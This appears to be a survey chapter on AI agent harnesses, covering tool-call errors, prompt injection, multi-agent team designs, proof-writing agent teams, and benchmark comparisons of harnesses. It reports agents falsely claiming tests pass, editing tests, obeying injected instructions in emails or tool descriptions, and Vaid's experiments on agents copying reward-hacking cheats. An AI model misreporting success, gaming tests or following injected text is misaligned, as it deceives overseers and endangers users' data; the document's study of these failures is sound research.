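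Patel and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 309 requests from BFCL v4, a benchmark for tool calls. A model passed a request only if it made every required call with the expected inputs. With ordinary structured calls, the five Claude models scored between 80.9% and 86.4%, and the nine OpenAI models between 66.7% and 81.9%. The failure rates probably overstate how often current models make harmful mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol is far better than GPT-4o, from 2024, at practical work such as software repair, yet it scored 72.2% and GPT-4o scored 81.9%. The scoring ignores punctuation and capital letters but otherwise requires the inputs to match, so it may count a reasonable alternative as an error.

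Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out some tool calls when a task needed about 70 independent calls at once. In a larger test where it could write the calls as code, it made all 100.

A model can also call the right tool and misread the result. If the agent repairing `pages.py` ran the tests from the wrong folder, the test program might find no tests, and the model could mistake the lack of failures for a pass. Yang and colleagues reduced one such ambiguity by having the harness display a message when a command succeeded without output. Misread results can cause many failures when the model writes scripts, as they probably did for Gemma and Nemotron when Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns.

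The last kind of error is a false report of success. A simple loop ends whenever the model stops calling tools, so the agent could skip the fifth call in the example and just state that the tests pass. A harness can prevent this by running the tests itself. Rai similarly scored each task by checking the simulated accounts and records, regardless of what the agent had written about them. Gertler and colleagues warn that an agent with enough access could edit a test to accept incomplete work, so even a real pass can be misleading.

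### Prompt injection

Tools also expose an agent to text from strangers. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The model receives its instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach it to treat tool results only as information, but this format doesn't guarantee that it will. An agent asked to summarise an inbox might therefore follow an instruction in one of the emails to forward private files.

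Gertler and colleagues argue that much of this vulnerability lies in the harness, which brings outside text into the context and turns the model's output into actions. They describe a reported flaw in a connection between the code editor Cursor and the database service Supabase. An agent that could operate the database received text submitted by ordinary users, and it could carry out instructions in that text using its own permissions. Tool descriptions can also contain hidden instructions, and a tool's owner can change the tool after someone has approved it.

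In November 2026, Rai tested a component that uses a language model to choose which tools the main agent sees, and found that a malicious tool description could fully control its choices. The test used mid-sized open-weight models, and an agent built on a leading model with additional safeguards may be much harder to attack.

Because a model may fail to recognise an injected instruction, the harness also has to limit what the agent can do if it obeys one. Permission rules can let a research agent search and read freely but require a person's approval before it signs in, uploads a file or submits a form. A *sandbox* restricts the files and network connections that the agent's programs can reach. An agent needs both protections because it can still delete the files it is supposed to be working on inside a secure sandbox, and an approval rule cannot stop a program that has already escaped the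 sandbox.

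## Teams of agents

A tool call can also start another agent. The harness gives a second model a task, lets it work in its own loop, and returns that model's final report as the result of the call. Other teams have no lead agent, and their members write to each other or to a shared record.

### Five arrangements

In CAMEL (2023), two copies of ChatGPT play roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer who have to build a trading program. The trader gives one instruction at a time and the programmer replies with a solution, until the trader declares the task complete. They communicate only through chat messages. The models sometimes slipped out of their roles, and the programmer started giving instructions.

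MetaGPT (2023) replaced the conversation with a production line modelled on a software company. A product manager writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager divides up the work, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. Each agent publishes its document to a shared pool, and the others read only the kinds of document their roles need. Fixed formats make vague hand-overs less likely, but a wrong requirement can carry through every later step.

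AutoGen (2023) is a Microsoft library for programming conversations between agents. It treats a language model, a person and a program that runs code as the same kind of component, one that receives messages and replies to them. The programmer can set which component replies to which, or let a model choose the next speaker.

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a few rounds the harness takes the majority answer. The Google-led study *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that debate does not reliably beat sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer, which requires no communication. Discussion can also make answers worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues,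 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents had exchanged answers over several rounds. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had read each other's first answers. Some teams agreed too early, and others dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given. Because the sample contained only failures, it doesn't measure how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

The last arrangement has an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results:

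```
parts   = orchestrator(task)
reports = run one worker on each part, in parallel
answer  = orchestrator(task, reports)
```

A worker usually starts with little more than its assignment in its context window, and it returns only a report to the orchestrator. Claude Code and Anthropic's research product already worked this way in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

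### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Suppose the task is to find which of 12 companies changed auditors last year, and each company's annual report is 50,000 tokens long. A single agent that opens one report per call and keeps the earlier ones in its context sends 50,000 tokens to the model on the first call, 100,000 on the second and 600,000 on the twelfth, or 3.9 million in total. Four workers with three reports each send 300,000 tokens apiece, or 1.2 million in total, plus a little for the orchestrator. Because they work in parallel, they finish in the time of three calls instead of 12, and no context window holds more than 150,000 tokens, which limits context rot. A single agent could save as many tokens by noting each answer and dropping the report from its context, but it would still need 12 calls.

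The companies' reports are independent of each other, so a mistake about one does not affect the rest. Other tasks have no independent parts. In PlanCraft, a benchmark based on *Minecraft*, Kim and colleagues watched agents make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. Teams with an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did any necessary work, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages used up the team's budget.

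A task can also look separable when its parts share an unstated decision. Suppose two agents add page links to the 11-page website from the tool-use example. One agent writes a function that numbers the pages from 0 to 10, and the other writes links numbered from 1 to 11. Each part passes its own tests, but no link leads to the first page and the last link leads nowhere. A single agent would probably avoid this mistake, because its first decision would still be in its context when it wrote the second part. Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for the information lost when agents have to compress what they know into messages.

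Teams can also supply a reviewer that has not read the author's reasoning. Tsui found that models more readily correct an error when somebody else seems to have made it, which suggests that a separate reviewer should help. But two copies of one model are not independent, so the reviewer may share the author's blind spots and miss the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

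### Single agents against teams

Early comparisons often gave the team different prompts or tools, or more computation, than the single agent. Kim and colleagues tried to change only how the agents were arranged. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Teams had up to four agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total iterations, so each agent in a team got fewer iterations than an agent working alone.

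| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Discussion among peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts from websites) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in *Minecraft*) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

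The financial questions are easy to divide among agents, because one worker can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. Teams whose workers never communicated, and whose outputs the harness simply joined together, scored lowest, at 17.0%. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, this kind of team scored 35.0%, a single agent 34.4% and a team with an orchestrator 27.8%. The results for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences in those scores mean little.

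Teams scored on average 0.3% lower than single agents, in relative terms, across all the benchmarks and arrangements. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance.

They also fitted a regression to predict when more agents help, and calculated a threshold from two of the terms that involve the number of agents:

```
effect of more agents = 0.040 - 0.236 × P

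P = the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average
```

The effect becomes negative when P exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%, so if one agent already succeeds on almost half of the tasks, adding more will probably make things worse. This rule is rough. It leaves out a smaller term, which suggests that overlapping work becomes slightly more useful as teams grow. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45%, and discussion among peers improved the Workbench score even though it started at 62.9%. Measuring how the agents coordinated added little to the predictions. The full regression explained 37.3% of the variation in results it had not seen, while a version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. The full version was more useful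 for choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of unseen cases.

The strongest models in this study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that newer models benefit more from teamwork on some tasks. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, which each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number per token. Much of the team's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to search, which an agent working alone could also have had. But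 the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either alone.

Sharing information is harder for agents than dividing a search. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 cases, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%. Groups of people often fail at this task in the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows.

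Separate agents also do badly when each one works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated users whose agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget, while the food orders improved when the harness blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. One run of the paper's 74 scenarios with Claude Opus 5 processed about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario.

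Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that developers start with the simplest arrangement that could work. Six months later, the company published *Building agents* (2026), a guide to moving work from subagents back into the main agent's loop.

### How teams fail

The best-known catalogue of failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). The first version covered 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A later version covered more than 200 tasks in seven frameworks, including AutoGen. Experts read the complete records of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 types. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The dataset has over 1,600 labelled records, according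 to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

The 14 types fall into three categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives their approximate shares in one breakdown:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design and specification | 42% | An agent ignores its role, repeats finished steps or has no clear rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Information doesn't reach the agent that needs it, or agents make conflicting assumptions |
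| Checking and stopping | 21% | A checker accepts a wrong result, or an agent ends the work too early |

Cemri, Pan and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and better orchestration, and neither was enough. They concluded that teams needed deeper changes to their structure.

The catalogue helps explain why a particular team failed, but it does not measure how much harm teamwork causes. Single agents also ignore instructions, repeat steps and stop early, so some of these failures would have happened without a team. The percentages are shares of the observed failures and would differ for frameworks with better stopping rules.

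Newer models fail in different ways. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but the agents abandoned many of them because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing real work on shared files. Giving the agents fixed roles, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference. All of the games were bad, including those from teams that merged most of their changes. The interfaces were confusing and the pace was too fast for human players.

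### The proof teams of 2026

Large teams have produced their most impressive results in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof for human readers in 1995, and the agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, where a program checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines with 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told the agents which part to prioritise.

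The speed came from agents working in parallel, since a single agent writing 100 tokens per second without a break would need almost two years to produce six billion. Those tokens would cost about $240,000 at the Fable 5.2 price, not counting input.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run, in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and nobody directed them. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the run does not show how much the additional agents contributed.

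Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project, in which the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents. The agents started from a blueprint that the company gave them, and in 24 days they wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The project found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and took another route, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

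A team at Tsinghua University, which had earlier checked parts of the same classification, measured how much parallel work sped up its system. The system proves shared prerequisites only once, runs independent tasks side by side and makes changes that might affect the whole project one at a time. It was 4.2 times faster than without parallel tasks, according to a Chinese news report by 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

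OpenAI used a far larger team, of about 10,000 agents, on an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents worked for 88 hours and proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. Live Science, which reported the result in September 2026, also described a dispute over who first found the method.

### What proof checking explains

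Lean removes several of the problems in Cemri, Pan and colleagues' catalogue. An agent can use another agent's theorem without reading or trusting its proof, and a false step cannot spread because Lean rejects it. The formal statement of a theorem also defines exactly what one agent passes to another, so it settles details that agents might otherwise interpret differently, such as whether page numbers start at 0 or 1.

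The agents' first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem used the same checker but failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The work succeeded when they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues designed for such projects (*Prove2Me*, 2026). Prove2Me stores each theorem as a separate statement that nobody can change. An agent can prove it, disprove it, or submit a sketch that derives it from smaller statements, which become new tasks for other agents. A graph of the statements shows which are ready to prove. Since each proof has its own file, agents don't overwrite each other's work or wait for the whole project to recompile.

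So the agents needed both a checker and a shared record of the remaining work. The second Fermat team did not use Prove2Me, but its own database and list of milestones served some of the same purposes.

Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups also had published proofs, which supplied most of the plan. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, welcomed Claude's proof as an extraordinary achievement in formalisation. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. A known plan cannot explain the Navier–Stokes result, where the checker probably helped most by letting a huge team pursue many ideas and reliably recognise a correct proof.

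Most work has no checker as reliable as Lean. A test suite covers only some of a program's possible inputs, and no program can determine whether a fantasy game is fun. The proof teams' success is therefore good evidence that large teams can succeed at tasks with exact hand-overs and reliable checks, but much weaker evidence that they can succeed at writing reports or designing products.

Even Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If the statement leaves out a condition or means something trivial, a valid proof of it is useless. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the intended claim. On Prove2Me, people check the main theorem, its definitions and the milestones. Agents can add intermediate statements freely, because a badly chosen one can waste effort without making the main theorem false. To help people who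 don't know Lean, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original informal version. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program also confirmed that the formal statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

The software around a checker can also have gaps. False proofs spread through a library shared by a team of 100 agents at Google DeepMind despite automatic checking, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

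### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

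Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, with each program marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The first cheating came from the wording of the instructions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Unlike the instructions for single agents, theirs included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

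Vaid then showed agents the same cheat but varied the recorded verdict. In one experiment, 96% copied a cheat marked as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced this to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents then shown those cheats still cheated. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, and their written reasoning often mentioned it. But the cheat also shows them how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which would explain why so many copied it even when it was recorded as rejected.

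A warning worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted. With two warnings about an unlabelled cheat, 2 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 61 when nobody gave a warning.

To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation. When the record for their first problem showed an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem, even though its record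 was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

These rates depend heavily on the model. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, including all those in the network experiments. A single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96% in a direct comparison, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This does not establish that Anthropic's models are generally more honest, since Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

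The experiments also gave agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because honest work could never pass. Most real tasks have an honest solution, and agents might copy cheats less often when they can find one. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a program tailored to the visible tests doesn't enter the shared record as an approved example.

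## What the harness adds to task performance

The experiments so far mostly changed one part of a harness at a time, such as its memory or its tools. But programmers usually have to choose a whole harness, and companies promote theirs with benchmark scores. Liu and Han cite Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that advertised a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code with the same model.

Such advertisements rely on the claim that a more elaborate harness gets more out of a model. Readers can easily confuse this with the much better supported claim that a model needs some harness to act at all. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early harness based on retrieval and 28.3% with CodeR, a harness optimised for the task. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 13.1% for the "model only" and 54.6% in its best harness.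 Even the "model only" test must have used some software, since a model cannot click on a page by itself.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 software faults in two ways. In the first, the model had to write out its changes as a patch in an exact format, and the grading software could not apply 69.1% of the patches. The model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks this way. In the second, the model edited the files with tools and the benchmark's own software exported the changes, which raised GLM 5.1's score to 71.2%. Much of the first score therefore measured whether GLM 5.1 could format a patch. A harness can solve this problem with a command line and a few lines of code, so the result does not support using an elaborate one.

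### Swaps and reruns

Researchers can measure how much the harness contributes by running the same model in different harnesses. They can then compare that effect with the effect of changing the model while keeping the harness fixed. They also need to run the same model on the same tasks in the same harness more than once. Models generate tokens partly at random, so an unchanged agent will pass some tasks that it failed the first time and fail some that it passed. A gap between two harnesses means little if two runs of one harness differ by as much.

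*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores along these lines:

```
score = overall average
      + effect of the model
      + effect of the harness
      + interaction between them
      + variation between reruns
```

The interaction between a model and a harness is how much better or worse the pair performs than their separate averages would predict, and it can be large. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, scored from 0 to 100. The overall average was 65.0. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 across the harnesses, and the harness Goose averaged 62.5 across the models. If the effects of the model and the harness added up, Qwen would have scored about 50 in Goose, but it scored 25.9.

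### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran the most careful comparison of this kind. They tested seven models in each of three harnesses that programmers use every day, and reran each model at least once. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never compacts the history. The other two, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, add typed file tools, long instructions and automatic compaction.

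The main tests used tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han separated out the 45 hardest because they thought a harness would matter most there. The benchmark's annotators had expected each of these to take a person more than an hour. Another 447 tasks formed a larger set for detecting small differences. The agents had no internet access. In early runs that allowed it, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

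No harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each harness came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Four models also attempted the larger set. Where the table has two numbers, the second is a rerun:

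| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Across these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. But for a single model, the data usually rule out only differences of more than 5 points.

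Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. On the hard tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of the outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Scores moved much less because most of the changes cancelled out. The files that the agents edited followed the same pattern. The overlap between two attempts, where 1 means identical sets of files, was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for different harnesses and 0.74 for different models.

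If a harness were better suited to certain tasks, it should do better on the same ones in each run. With the two Qwen models, two harnesses got different results on a hard task in both runs in 12 cases. The same harness did better both times in five of those cases, and a different one did better each time in the other seven, which is about what we would expect from chance.

The two clear exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, it trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. A likely reason is that OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code had 52 attempts in which a response reached the limit, but it prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised the limit in OpenCode and repeated the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase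 fits this explanation but was not statistically significant.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average gap of 14 percentage points. On the larger set, the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. So a gap between harnesses on one set of tasks may not hold on other tasks from the same benchmark, even with the same model.

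### How many tasks a comparison needs

The hard set is too small to detect most differences between harnesses. If two runs typically disagree on about six of its 45 tasks, only those six can show which harness is better. Even if one harness won all six, the result would barely be statistically significant, because two equally good harnesses would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶), and the usual threshold is 5%. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Detecting a difference as small as Zhipu's 2.4 points would require an even larger test.

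A single run can also mislead in a large test. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

The same model gave similar results on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a specialised programming language for business software, compared Claude Code with GitHub Copilot using five runs per task. Copilot led by 1.0 point with Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Code led by 3.4 points with Opus 4.6. Neither difference was significant,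 but changing the model while keeping the same harness made a significant difference both times.

### Token costs

The choice of harness can affect cost much more than it affects the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to be a detectable gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

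The cost depends on how much fixed text the harness sends with every call, how much of the history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The fixed text, which consists of instructions and tool descriptions, is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Without compaction, the total input is roughly:

```
input = N × p + g × N × (N - 1) / 2

N = number of steps
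p = fixed text sent with every call
g = tokens added to the history at each step
```

A harness with little fixed text can therefore use more tokens than one with more, if the model takes more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. By this formula, Claude Code's longer instructions add about 1.6 million tokens, but mini-SWE-agent's extra steps add more than that if each step adds more than about 360 tokens to the history. In the experiment, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses with this model.

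A harness that costs more to run does not always perform better. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but it fully completed only 24.8% of tasks in Nanobot, compared with 31.0% in OpenClaw.

### Where larger gaps come from

Other studies report much larger effects. Liu and Han cite spreads between harnesses of 23.8 points from an earlier version of *Harness-Bench* and 27.4 points from an earlier version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*. Gertler and colleagues highlight a sixfold difference on SWE-Bench Mobile, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in the code editor Cursor.

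The sixfold difference is the weakest of these. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) has only 50 tasks, so the scores amount to one task solved with OpenCode and six with Cursor. Even if Cursor also solved OpenCode's one task, the two would disagree on only five tasks, and if two harnesses were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same one about 6% of the time. The benchmark also covers 22 combinations of model and harness, which makes it easier to find one pair with a large difference. It counts a missing patch as a failure, so technical problems such as timeouts can also lower a score. Gertler and colleagues point out that the two harnesses may have used different amounts of computation.

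The current version of *Harness-Bench* reports more moderate differences between harnesses. For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points, and some of that is probably noise because Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a gap of 39.2 points. In Goose, it kept calling tools named `read` and `read_file`, which Goose does not offer. Other models read files from the command line instead. Without Qwen, six of the seven harnesses average within 1.3 points of each other, and Nanobot is about 3 points below the lowest of these.

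In the current version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Qwen 3.6-flash scored 62.8% in Hermes Agent and 38.5% in GenericAgent, a gap of 24.3 points. With GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gap between the same two harnesses was about 10 points. Noise cannot explain the gaps, because Zheng and colleagues ran each of their 350 tasks three times. The kind of poor connection to the benchmark that held OpenClaw to 19.3% cannot explain them either, because every harness in the main comparison used the full version of the connection.

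GenericAgent, which aims to save tokens, accounts for much of this. With Qwen, it cost $39 for the whole benchmark, compared with $104 for Hermes Agent. Without GenericAgent and a variant of it, the gaps fall to 10.3 points with Qwen, 4.4 with GLM and 5.6 with DeepSeek. The gap is still largest with Qwen, the weakest model.

A harness can also matter a great deal when the context window is very small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. The first resent the full conversation, while the second shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, and three other models also did better with the second. This is good evidence that context management works when space is short, but few programmers today would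 run an agent in a window so small that Claude Code's instructions alone would fill most of it.

The strongest evidence that the harness affects performance comes from frontier models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% in OpenHands and 30.2% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in Pi. Which model appeared better therefore depended on the harness. Each result comes from one scored run, but Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands, a far larger difference than reruns would normally produce.

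Li and colleagues traced some of the failures to specific causes in the records. Pi sets no time limit on a command unless the model sets one. GPT-6 Astra usually did, but across two of the benchmarks 34 runs in Pi hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 was repeating an edit call that lacked the text to insert. openJiuwen, by contrast, prompted models to continue after a response was cut short, and 48 of the 100 runs it kept going this way earned some credit. Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks.

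Small additions, such as a default time limit in Pi or a prompt to continue in OpenCode, would fix these faults. A harness seems to hurt performance most when it gives the model no usable feedback after an ordinary mistake, and which mistakes matter depends on the model.

### Dividing up the variance

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, estimated the size of each contribution. They corrected a widely used set of programming tasks, leaving 642, and ran three open-weight models in three harnesses:

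| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65%.

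The typical deviation from the average was about 3.9 percentage points for a model and 1.3 for a harness, so the model mattered about three times as much. Measured by variance, it mattered nine times as much, but variance exaggerates the contrast because it uses squared differences.

The split also depends on which models and harnesses Dan and colleagues included. All three models solved most of the tasks, so neither the model nor the harness could affect the results much. Adding a weak model would have raised the model's share, and adding a badly matched harness would have raised the harness's share. Only one attempt per task counted, so the 65% mixes random variation with cases where a particular pairing suits a particular task.

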